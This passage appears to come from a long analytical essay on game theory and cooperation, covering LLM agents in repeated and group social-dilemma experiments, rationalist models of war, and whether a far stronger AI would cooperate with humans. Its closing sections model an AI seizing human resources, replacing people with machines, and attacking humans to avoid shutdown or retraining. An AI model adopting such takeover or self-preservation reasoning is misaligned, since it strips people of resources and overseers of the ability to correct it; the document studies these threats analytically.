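| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 42% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 44% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 28% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 35% |

The results without noise average 5%, the same as for the four American models. The Chinese models differed more from one another than they did as a group from the American ones. Averaged over the three prompts, noise reduced cooperative takeovers by 10 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. With noise, Qwen3-Max went from the fewest aggressive takeovers to the most, so a test without mistakes would have poorly predicted how its strategies perform when mistakes occur.

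### Groups of 4 and 64

Most shared problems involve more than two parties. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the method to three 20-round games played by groups.

- **Public goods.** Each player keeps one unit or contributes it. Contributions double in value, and the whole group shares them equally.
- **Collective risk.** Each player again keeps or contributes one unit. If at least half contribute, everyone receives two units.
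- **Shared resource.** Players harvest from a stock that grows back. It stays full if everyone shows restraint, but if everyone harvests intensively in the first round, it is gone for good.

Players could see how many others had cooperated but not who. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies for every combination of game and attitude. This time the attitudes were "collective", which put the group first, and "selfish", which put the player first.

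Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 people who each used one of these models with one of the attitudes. In every generation, each user played four games in random groups and then looked at the payoff of one other user. The higher that payoff was compared with their own, the more likely they were to copy the other's model and attitude. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the other user's is higher by d, the probability of copying is

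1/(1 + e^(−d)),

which is 50% when the payoffs are equal and 62% when d is 0.5. Users also occasionally switched model or attitude at random.

The table gives averages from the end of 100 runs of 2,000 generations each. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff possible in the game and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
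|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish users dominated all three games, and almost nobody contributed in the public goods game. When Willis and colleagues varied how strongly users favoured higher payoffs, the numbers changed, but larger groups were still at greater risk of poor outcomes.

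In Zúñiga Bolívar's two-player experiment, cooperative strategies took over most often with GPT-5.4 Mini. But in groups of 64, 65% of users adopted the model's selfish strategies in the public goods game, and 80% did in the collective risk game. Good results in pairs may therefore not carry over to large groups.

### Why large groups are harder

The two sets of experiments differ in several ways besides the number of players. The group games were much shorter, so an early loss mattered more, and users kept experimenting with other attitudes. The populations were also larger, and Zúñiga Bolívar does not settle whether population size or the method of selection explains the contrast. But Willis and colleagues compared groups of 4 and 64 using the same models, games and rules for copying, so group size clearly matters.

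One reason, which also appears in Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, is that a contributor gets less back in a larger group. In the public goods game, a player who contributes one unit loses a net 0.5 units in a group of 4 and about 0.97 units in a group of 64.

This alone would not defeat patient players. Suppose the game had no fixed end and every player threatened to stop contributing for ever after a single defection. Contributing would then pay at a discount factor δ of at least 1/3 in a group of 4 and about 0.49 in a group of 64. (The stricter limits on group size for learning programs apply to strategies that rely on changes in the environment instead of this threat.)

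But the threat only works if nearly everyone in the group is willing to cooperate. If one user in ten never contributes, about 66% of random groups of 4 contain no such user, compared with about 0.1% of groups of 64. A strategy that stops at the first defection would almost never sustain cooperation in the larger groups, while a more tolerant one lets some members benefit without contributing. Unlike in a pair, retaliation in a group also hurts the other contributors and may lead them to stop too.

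Cooperators are also more likely to be grouped only with each other when groups are small. If half of all users are collective, about one in 16 random groups of four will consist entirely of collective users, while a random group of 64 essentially never will. All-collective groups do well, and other users copy their members. Willis and colleagues think this explains why cooperation survived better in small groups.

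Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) found in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* that the number of groups also matters. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 units in total, there is a probability p that a catastrophe destroys everything the players have kept. Within a group, whoever contributes least has the highest expected payoff, unless a catastrophe is certain to leave everyone with nothing.

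Huynh and colleagues measured how five models played, then calculated which would spread if players copied those with higher payoffs. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed the least relative to its partners. At p = 0.9, groups then reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if all models were equally likely. In a population of 30 that formed many random groups, selection at moderate and high risk instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its equal share. Cooperation therefore did better when players could copy members of other, more successful groups.

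Competition between groups may also encourage cooperation. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, divided six players into two teams. In two of the three small models they tested, repeated play combined with team competition produced more cooperation than either did alone. However, in the combined setting they also told players to care about their team's score. Two teammates earned 6 points between them if both cooperated, 5 if one defected and 2 if both did, so cooperating with a teammate always raised the team's score. This change of goal may partly explain the higher cooperation.

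Groups can also fail without anyone being selfish. *Worse Together* (2026) compared a single agent that coordinated for everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Across four environments, the separate agents often did worse. The causes included declining participation, unfinished work and requests that never reached or influenced the agent. A team leader or extra guidance could restore performance, so some of these problems are organisational, and greater patience would not solve them.

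### Changing the chance of another round

If foresight leads to cooperation, a model should cooperate more when future rounds are more likely. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested this with models that chose each move after reading the payoffs, the history and the chance that the match would end. The models competed against ten fixed strategies, including Tit-for-Tat and Grim Trigger, in a population of 24. The more successful players multiplied over five phases.

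The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. The table's middle columns give the total expected payoff from always cooperating or always defecting against Grim Trigger. These totals ignore the 30-round limit, which matches rarely reached. The last two columns give the share of moves on which each model cooperated, across all opponents.

| Chance of ending after each round | δ | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
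|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini behaved roughly as it should according to the theory. GPT-4o mini cooperated most in the tournament where it had the least reason to, and died out there by the third phase, while Gemini grew from 2 players to 16. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the population results could have been different, but the collapse in Gemini's cooperation is too large to attribute to chance.

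The models also gave a reason for each move. In a sample from the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, 146 of Gemini's 148 reasons mentioned how long the match might last, compared with 3 of GPT-4o mini's 10. One of GPT-4o mini's explanations cited the 75% figure but gave it too little weight, recommending cooperation to build trust in case the game continued.

Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models reason about the game instead of reciting what they have read, because no published text could contain the winning strategy for these new populations. But a model could have learned a simpler rule, such as "defect when the game is short", which appears in many introductions to game theory.

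Changing the payoffs as well as the chance of ending would help separate the two explanations. Suppose the chance of ending stays at 75%, the partner is known to play Grim Trigger, and the reward for mutual cooperation rises from 3 to 4.5. The expected total payoff is then 6 for cooperating and still 5.3 for defecting. A model that calculates should switch to cooperation, while one that has learned to defect in short games would keep defecting.

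### Calculation or habit?

Huynh and colleagues' catastrophe game allows a similar test, because the best contribution depends on the risk of catastrophe, p. If every player contributes an equal share of 20, each is sure to keep the other 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, or 40(1 − p) on average. The group therefore does best by contributing nothing when p is below 1/2 and 20 each when it is above.

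The ordinary prompt said that the group "must" reach the target and did not tell players their own goal. Another version used neutral wording and said that only the player's own final payoff mattered. The table shows the average total contribution per player when all six players used the same model.

| Risk and prompt | Best for the group | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.20 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen3-235B |
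|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk, ordinary prompt | 0 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 37.4 | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| No risk, goal stated | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 36.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| 10% risk, goal stated | 0 | 7.7 | 19.8 | 36.7 | 20.2 | 6.4 |
| 90% risk, goal stated | 20 | 20.1 | 20.2 | 38.7 | 20.0 | 10.1 |

Under the ordinary prompt, four of the five models paid to prevent a catastrophe even when there was no risk of it. Neither caution nor concern for others can explain this, because the money helped nobody. When the prompt stated the goal, Claude and Gemini mostly stopped paying at zero risk, but they still contributed as much at a 10% risk as at 90%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna raised its contribution from a low amount to the equal share as the risk rose. A very cautious player might reasonably pay at 10%, so the zero-risk results are stronger evidence that the models contribute out of habit.

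In separate questions about the ordinary game, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which choice had the higher payoff at each level of risk. Yet they contributed almost the same amount at every level they were asked about. This is a problem for the argument from foresight, which depends on agents following the best strategy if they can work it out.

Familiar habits can also undermine cooperation. Groups of Qwen3-235B usually contributed steadily for nine rounds and then gave nothing in the last. They reached the target in only 2% of games, although every failed group would have succeeded if its members had repeated their previous moves. Qwen stopped contributing just as often when its contribution was essential as when it wasn't needed, so it seems to have responded to the round number rather than the stakes.

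*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests concern for the future more directly. Four copies of a model each managed an electricity user that could generate power, store it, reduce its demand and draw on a shared reserve. The reserve grew back fastest when half full. Each agent was told in its prompt to keep its own supply running for as long as possible, and was warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone.

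In the hardest condition, the agents together needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the reserve, which could replace at most 9.17, but they could still preserve it by using less. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how self-interested optimisers would behave and compared the reserve with its most productive level.

| Players | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Self-interested optimisers, δ = 0.95 | 0% |
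| Self-interested optimisers, δ = 0.9 | 58% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 | 39% to 58% |

The models damaged their own future supply, as fairly impatient optimisers would. When the reserve could replace as much as the agents needed, all three models preserved it. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had withdrawn, so even a patient agent could have damaged the supply by failing to predict the others' withdrawals. The results therefore do not show that the models cared too little about the future.

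*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to distinguish calculation from memory of known results. It altered well-known experiments so that the familiar behaviour was no longer the best choice. In one version of the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was the better move in every round, whatever the partner did. Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of last rounds, as if it were still playing the ordinary game. Three of the ten models tested showed this last-round defection.

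Bin Tareaf also found that listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. An agent that compared the payoffs would have made the same choice either way. Such a test is useful even when a model's original behaviour looks sensible, because it shows whether that behaviour depends on how the game is worded.

In a bargaining game, Bin Tareaf varied what a player received for rejecting an offer. When rejection paid 40 points, a player should have refused any lower offer. Only one of twelve models set its minimum at 40, and it was the only one trained specifically to reason. The others were small models that anyone can download, and many of the models in the other experiments were also small or inexpensive. Stronger models may follow the payoffs more closely.

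More reasoning would not necessarily make language models more cooperative. Qwen3-8B always cooperated in Bin Tareaf's ordinary ten-round prisoner's dilemma, but an instruction to think step by step reduced its cooperation by 99 percentage points. This is consistent with backward induction, which leads players who know which round is the last to defect in every round.

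## Can a longer horizon make attack more attractive?

A more patient agent can have more reason to attack when it can permanently remove its rival and survive doing so. It suffers the losses of war once, but if it wins, it gains in every later round. If the victim can still retaliate and ruin both sides, a more patient agent has more reason to keep the peace. Both effects can occur between equally strong sides.

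### A move that ends the game

In the standard repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players survive every round, so a victim can always retaliate in the next one. Tit-for-Tat and Grim Trigger depend on this. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows how they fail without it, using the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. With no sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot first. Repetition doesn't help, however much they value the future, because a dead player cannot retaliate.

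Suppose two equally strong sides each earn 4 a round and spend 1 of it on arms, which leaves 3. Either can start a war, which costs each side 5 and which each wins with probability one half. The winner takes over the loser's income and no longer needs arms, so it has 8 a round from then on. The loser has nothing. An attacker can therefore expect an average of 4 a round, compared with 3 in peace. The totals are

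- peace: 3/(1 − δ)
- attack: 4/(1 − δ) − 5.

| δ | Peace | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 35 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 395 |

Attack is better when δ is above 0.8. The gain comes entirely from no longer spending on arms. If neither side needed arms, each would earn 4 a round in peace, and war would only add a loss of 5. The calculation also treats an even chance of 8 or nothing as worth 4, so an agent that dislikes gambling with its survival would need a larger gain to attack.

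In the general mechanism that Powell (2006) describes in *War as a Commitment Problem*, a side may prefer war if deterring its rival forever costs more than trying to eliminate it. US President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or into some form of dictatorship.

A one-time loss of 5 from war becomes trivial over a long enough future, but permanent damage does not. In Powell's model, war permanently destroys a fixed share of the resources. If neither side gains by striking first, very patient sides prefer war only when that share is smaller than the share they spend on arms. In the example, the two sides spend 2 of their combined 8 on arms, so a war that permanently destroyed more than a quarter of the winner's income would not be worth starting at any δ.

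### Advantages that grow

In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) found a similar effect in another model, where conflict wastes more resources when the two sides value the future more. Waste also increases with the resources they start with, how fast those resources can grow and how effective conflict is. The model does not let the sides settle, so it does not show that patience can start a conflict.

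*Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) shows that patience can also lead to war between sides that understand each other perfectly and could settle. War does damage now, but a side that gets ahead today is better placed to get further ahead tomorrow. A side that settles gets a share of what is available today and gives up the chance of a permanent advantage.

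Growth has much the same effect as patience. If all incomes in the arms example grow by 10% a round, an agent with a δ of 0.75 chooses as if its δ were 0.825. This raises the value of peace from 12 to about 17.1 and the value of attack from 11 to about 17.9, so the agent now prefers attack.

*Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2005) traces conflict to adversaries' inability to enforce long-term agreements about arms, and identifies conditions in which even short-term peace deals break down. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) tested the theory in a laboratory and found, as predicted, that conflict became more likely as the future became more important. In repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, by contrast, people generally cooperated more as δ rose. The effect of a longer horizon on people's behaviour therefore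 seems to depend on the game they are playing.

### Retaliation that ruins both sides

Now suppose that the victim of an attack can always strike back and leave both sides with nothing. An attack is worth −5 at any δ, while peace is still worth 6 at a δ of 0.5 and 30 at 0.9. Greater patience therefore makes peace more attractive relative to attack, as it does when defection can cause the collapse of a system that everyone depends on.

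Retaliation does not have to be certain. If it ruins both sides with probability ρ, an attack is worth

4(1 − ρ)/(1 − δ) − 5.

When ρ is 1/4, this is always 5 less than the value of peace, so no amount of patience makes an attack worthwhile.

The threat must also be credible. A victim that has already lost everything gains nothing by striking back, so an attacker might expect a self-interested victim not to retaliate. Automatic retaliation would make the threat credible but could be triggered by accident. If it had a 1% chance of ruining both sides by mistake in each round, the value of peace would fall from 30 to about 27.5 at a δ of 0.9, and from 300 to about 151 at 0.99. The most patient agents therefore have the most to lose from an unreliable deterrent.

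### Holding out for a better deal

In the arms example, both sides would do better if they both disarmed. At a δ of 0.9, each would get 40 from disarming, compared with 30 from armed peace and 35 from war. But they would first have to agree on terms, such as who gives up which weapons. Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that patience makes a deal easier to enforce but can make it harder to reach.

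In this model, two states choose between two deals, each of which favours one of them. Both hold out, and neither gets the benefits of cooperation until one gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal, using Grim Trigger. More patient states can enforce more deals. But they also gain more from winning the better deal, because they will enjoy it for a long time, and they lose less by waiting for it.

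If the states don't agree immediately, the expected delay is

g/(r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − g)).

Here g is how much more a state gets each year from one deal than from the other, and c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly losses from not cooperating. The discount rate r is about 0.1 when the yearly δ is 0.9, and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. If g = 1 and c₁ = c₂ = 5, the average delay is one year at r = 0.1 and ten years at r = 0.01.

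The longer delay is no worse by the states' own reckoning, because they lose about 9% of the discounted benefits of cooperation in both cases. But it leaves more time for accidents. If their weapons carry a 1% yearly risk of accidental war, the risk over ten years is about 10%.

The result depends partly on the assumption that only two deals are possible. In standard bargaining models, states that can propose any compromise and know each other's interests agree immediately, however patient they are. If each state is unsure how much the other needs a deal, long delays can return, because a state can hold out to show that it will not accept a poor offer.

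Fearon finds such behaviour in trade talks. Negotiators concluded the Kennedy Round in May 1967, shortly before the US government's negotiating authority expired. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. These cases fit the prediction that a firm deadline speeds up agreement, although domestic politics and complex issues can also cause delay.

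### Which causes of war would better simulation remove?

Because war is costly, there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon's 1995 paper gives the example of two sides dividing $100. Either could instead start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon identifies two main reasons rational sides might still fight. They may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to a deal.

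Simulation would help most when the two sides simply misjudge their chances of winning. If both are certain of victory, each expects $80 from war, and no split can satisfy both. Fearon attributes such disagreements between sides with the same facts to their limited ability to handle a complex problem. Two sufficiently good simulators with the same facts should reach the same odds, which would make a settlement possible again.

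Private information is harder to deal with, because a simulator needs facts that the other side may be hiding. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's odds of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better information about both armies but could not use it to persuade Russia to compromise. Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of their forces, and explaining the plan of attack could have ruined it.

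Missing information can make it rational to risk war. Suppose one side proposes how to split the $100 without knowing whether war would cost its rival $20 or $5. The rival will accept $30 in the first case but needs $45 in the second. The proposer can avoid war by offering $45 and keeping $55. If it offers only $30, it keeps $70 if the rival accepts, but a refusal means a war worth $30 to the proposer. The lower offer is still the better choice if the chance that the rival faces the higher cost is above 62.5%. An agent with a better simulator but the same information would take the same gamble.

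Commitment problems remain even when both sides know everything. Suppose two sides divide 1 unit a round, and one side's chance of winning a war is about to fall permanently from 50% to 30%. The fighting itself would reduce that side's payoff by 1 unit. Its rival can offer it the whole unit now, but cannot credibly promise to be generous after becoming stronger. Fearon's model gives the following values for the declining side.

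| δ | War now | Best peaceful offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 2.8 |

The patient side attacks because it fears the terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack. Better forecasting could cause such a war by revealing a decline that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

Simulation could also replace the war itself. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, imagines two countries that dispute a territory and trust the same war simulator. They could run it once and give the territory to the simulated winner. Each would have the same chance of winning as in a real war, without the losses from fighting. Powell makes a similar argument about lotteries but notes that the sides may be unable to commit to accepting the result. In the arms example, a coin toss for the full 8 a round would be worth 40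 to each side at a δ of 0.9, more than war or armed peace. But the loser would still have its weapons, and going to war would be worth 35 to it, while accepting the result would leave it with nothing.

### When extinction risk makes agents impatient

The danger of destruction can also change how much agents value the future. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) model people who face two risks each year: a probability m of dying individually and a probability M that humanity becomes extinct. They leave out other reasons for discounting. A selfish person then has a discount factor of (1 − M)(1 − m). For a family of constant size that values its descendants' welfare equally, the factor is 1 − M, because births make up for individual deaths. If m is 2% and M is 1%, these factors are about 0.97 and 0.99. Births cannot make up for extinction, so a higher extinction risk makes even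 the family less patient.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat of extinction reduces the incentive to prevent it, except when people believe that a particular measure will work. The incentive also depends on how much of the risk the measure removes. For example, suppose an agent with a δ of 0.9 earns 3 a round until extinction.

| Extinction risk per round | Value of cutting it by one percentage point | Value of removing it entirely |
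|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 19.3 |

The paradox holds for the small reduction, but complete removal is worth more when the risk is higher.

In the arms example, extinction risk can make attack either less or more attractive, depending on where the risk comes from. If each round carries a 20% risk of extinction with or without war, an agent with a δ of 0.9 acts as if its δ were 0.72, which is below the threshold of 0.8, so it prefers peace. But if the risk comes from the rivalry, a successful attack removes it. At a δ of 0.75, a 10% risk of accidental mutual ruin in each round of armed peace lowers the value of peace from 12 to about 9.2. If the victim cannot retaliate, an attack is still worth 11, so the agent now prefers to attack.

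### When patient rivals benefit from peace

Whether patient rivals do better by keeping the peace than by attacking depends largely on how long a victory lasts, how much a side gains by striking first, how likely retaliation is, and whether the sides can verify each other's commitments. The table changes one feature of the arms example at a time and shows what would make peace at least as good as attack.

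| Feature changed | Needed at δ = 0.9 | Needed at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds at 8 before a new rival reduces the winner to 3 | At most 15 | At most 96 |
| Attacker's chance of winning | At most about 44% | At most about 38% |
| Chance that retaliation ruins both sides | At least 12.5% | At least about 24% |
| Each side's spending on arms | At most 0.5 | At most 0.05 |

Patience makes a temporary advantage less tempting, because the attacker risks losing everything permanently. In the other three rows, more patient rivals need stronger protection against attack.

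First-strike gains can also tempt impatient agents. At a δ of 0.5, attack is better than peace once the attacker's chance of winning exceeds about 69%. If each side can improve its odds by striking first, there may be no stable settlement. In the $100 example, suppose whoever strikes first wins 75% of the time. Each side then needs at least $55 to refrain from attacking, and $100 is not enough for both. Fearon doubts that such extreme cases are common. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same military technology until then. Smaller first-strike gains still make war more likely by leaving fewer settlements that both sides would keep.

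In the last row, where δ is 0.99, peace is the better choice only if the rivals give up almost all their arms. A side that secretly kept its weapons could then win easily, so the rivals need a way to verify disarmament. Clifton expects that AI systems' ability to modify themselves and inspect one another's inner workings will change which commitments are credible. This could help them keep a disarmament agreement, but it could also lead each side to race to bind itself to a threat before the other does. Observing one another might help the sides stop such commitments early, but it could also encourage these threats, since a binding threat is useful only if the other side can see it.

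## Would a much stronger agent still have reason to cooperate?

Reciprocity works only if the weaker side can make exploitation less profitable than cooperation. If it can't, patience gives the stronger side no reason to hold back, and the weaker side is safe only while the stronger side finds it useful, cares about it, or doesn't want what it owns. The debate about AI is therefore largely about whether people would stay useful to a system far more capable than they are.

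### How power changes the threshold

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the Grim Trigger threshold of 0.5 assumes that the partner can cut an exploiter's payoff to 1 in every later round. Suppose the partner is too weak to do this, so the exploiter still gets x. Cooperation then pays only if

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − x).

| Exploiter's payoff in later rounds (x) | δ needed for cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
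| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 or more | No δ is enough |

Patience can make up for a weak punishment only if exploitation yields less per round than cooperation in the long run. The threshold for δ also rises if the weaker player has less to offer. If mutual cooperation gives the stronger player 2 instead of 3, and x is 1, δ must be at least 0.75.

### The argument from biology

One argument for optimism is that many strong species live alongside weaker ones. Some of these relationships benefit both sides. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking their young, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents, and people protect bees because crops need pollination. In other cases, avoidance takes the stronger side less effort than conflict, as when swimmers keep away from jellyfish rather than try to exterminate them. Most often the stronger side ignores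 the weaker one, as people ignore plankton.

A very capable AI might treat people in any of these ways. Greater ability would make it better at conquest, but also better at avoiding conflict and finding useful trades. People might hire ants to inspect narrow pipes if they could communicate with them, and an AI could communicate with people. On this view, greater capability alone is no reason to expect conquest to be more common than it has been in the history of life.

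But that history is a biased sample, because the species around today are the ones that survived. Indifference is also safe only when the stronger side doesn't want the same resources. A farmer who clears a forest destroys the animals' habitat without bearing them any ill will. Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine* that humans and their livestock now account for more than 96% of the total mass of mammals. A more capable species tends to use more land and energy, so its goals conflict with those of other species more often. Bees are useful only until someone invents a cheaper way to pollinate crops. The biological examples show that coexistence is possible, but they provide little evidence about how likely it is when one side could use everything the other has.

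### Thompson's four cases

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) makes the optimistic case with an explicit model. A superintelligence does not value human welfare but wants zinc, which humans produce. Thompson then weakens the humans' position step by step.

| Humans' position | What restrains the AI | What a restrained AI does |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | Fines, or limits on its electricity and computing power | Buys the zinc |
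| They cannot punish it but can move to a rival AI's territory | The loss of future zinc | Takes only part of the zinc |
| They can neither punish it nor leave | The loss of future zinc | Taxes them |
| The AI has only one chance to take anything | Humans produce only what they need themselves | Pays in advance |

Punishment works only if it harms humans less than the theft does. Otherwise the AI knows they will tolerate the theft, much as societies tolerate some minor crime. The second case requires a rival that would take less, perhaps because it has less use for zinc.

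In the third case, a single AI controls everything, but it still has a stake in what humans produce. Suppose they produce 100 units a round. The AI can seize it all, after which people have little reason to work and produce only 20 a round, which it also takes. Or it can tax them 40 a round and leave them enough to keep producing. Let A be what the AI gets by seizing everything, L what it can take in each later round, and M the moderate tax. Taxing is at least as good when

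M/(1 − δ) ≥ A + δL/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives M ≥ (1 − δ)A + δL, and therefore

δ ≥ (A − M)/(A − L).

With these numbers the threshold is 60/80, or 0.75. Taxing is worth more than seizing at δ = 0.9 (400 versus 280) but less at δ = 0.5 (80 versus 120). The formula has the same form as the threshold for Grim Trigger, but here nobody has to carry out a threat, because people produce less when they expect to lose what they make.

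The fourth case draws on research into trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People keep no surplus, so there is almost nothing to steal, and anyone who wants more must pay people before they produce it. If later delivery is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring humans is worth 6, the AI pays in advance if its discount factor δ is at least 0.6. The model ends when humans deliver the zinc, so it doesn't consider whether the AI then takes back what remains of its payment.

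Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot impose credible sanctions, they cannot leave, and the AI cares little about the future. Thompson expects the last condition to fail, because software has no natural lifespan and its owners can back it up. But a long life does not by itself make an agent care about later years, and an AI that expects its owner to replace it next year may have a short future anyway.

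Even when the model works as intended, the result may be far from cooperation. An AI in the third case never trades, because it always gains more by taxing. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery. A patient AI that enslaved people would feed, heal and educate them if this increased their output.

### When humans can be replaced

The monopolist has a stake in people only while their production is the best use of the resources they hold. Suppose the AI in the last example could instead seize the 100 units, spend 500 on machines, and use the humans' land and energy to produce 60 units in every later round.

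| δ | Tax humans | Seize everything, then take what humans still produce | Seize everything and replace humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 120 | −340 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 280 | 140 |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 2,080 | 5,540 |

An impatient AI plunders, a moderately patient one taxes, and one with a δ above about 0.96 replaces people with machines. The machines are expensive, but the AI buys them only once and gains 20 more than the tax in every later round. If the machines produced only 30 a round, even the most patient AI would prefer to tax. Patience therefore protects people only if the AI cannot use their resources better without them.

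Thompson expects human work to stay valuable because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can use an hour of computing to produce either 10 units of zinc or research worth 100, while a person can produce 1 unit of zinc an hour and no research. The AI produces zinc ten times faster, but it gives up research worth 10 for each unit it makes. It therefore gains by buying zinc from people for less than 10 a unit.

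Comparative advantage means that a weaker party can have something to sell even if the stronger one is better at everything. But this argument only works if people keep their land, food and energy. If the resources that support a worker could instead run computers that produce more than the worker does, an AI strong enough to seize them gains more by doing so than by trading. Comparative advantage therefore may not give such an AI a reason to leave people their property.

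Thompson and the pessimists can agree that the AI is powerful, selfish and indifferent to people. Thompson denies that such an agent does best by taking everything, but pessimists don't accept that it will keep needing human producers. Each could be right at a different time, because an AI that relies on people to run mines, power stations and chip factories has a stake in their welfare but may lose it once robots can do the work.

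Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that has no use for what people own but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. People could pay it to stop, and the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay, but they would struggle to find anything to offer it.

### Legal rights and repeated trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose using law to make people useful to AIs. They consider AIs of roughly human ability, which might escape human control but would face a real risk in a fight with people. They accept that a much stronger system might need nothing from people and have no reason to fear them.

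They start with a prisoner's dilemma played once. Humans can attack a misaligned AI (one with goals people do not want it to have) by shutting it down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI can attack by permanently disempowering humans. Either side can instead ignore the other. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first, then the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
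| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

When an AI works partly for its own goals, both it and the company using it benefit from attacking the other. The company gains by replacing the AI, and the AI cannot pursue its goals if it is replaced.

Legal penalties would not help, because an AI that already expects humans to shut it down has nothing more to lose. Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted. Humans could still make an AI work for them, but the AI would now get 1,500 for obeying and humans would get 3,500. Obeying is then better for the AI than a war worth 1,000, and humans prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. But the solution is fragile. If a lone attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no right of this kind could work, because the AI would need at least 1,000 to obey and humans would need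 at least 3,000 to prefer the arrangement, for a total of 4,000. The right also comes at humans' expense, so an AI has reason to doubt that they will respect it for long.

Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. Humans and AIs would then make many ordinary deals, such as trading computing power for a cancer cure. Each deal would benefit both sides, and the prospect of further deals would make peace more valuable. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because a breach would leave nobody to sue.

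Their payoffs show how much trade this would take. Suppose future trade adds G to each side's payoff from peace. Attacking a peaceful partner then stops being profitable when G reaches 2,000. But mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that stays peaceful while the other attacks still gets 0. If each side thinks the other will attack with probability p, peace is the better choice when

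p ≤ (G − 2,000)/(G − 1,000).

| Value of future trade (G) | Each side's payoff from peace | Highest chance of attack at which peace is better |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5,000 | 0% |
| 2,500 | 5,500 | 33% |
| 3,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 11,000 | 14,000 | 90% |

Trade can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where each side does best by matching the other. The two sides need less trust in each other to cooperate when the trade is more valuable.

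As with equally strong rivals, greater patience increases both G and the value of a lasting victory. For a very patient AI, peace is better only if its own resources plus its gains from trade are worth more each year than everything it could control after winning. This is the same comparison as in Thompson's third case.

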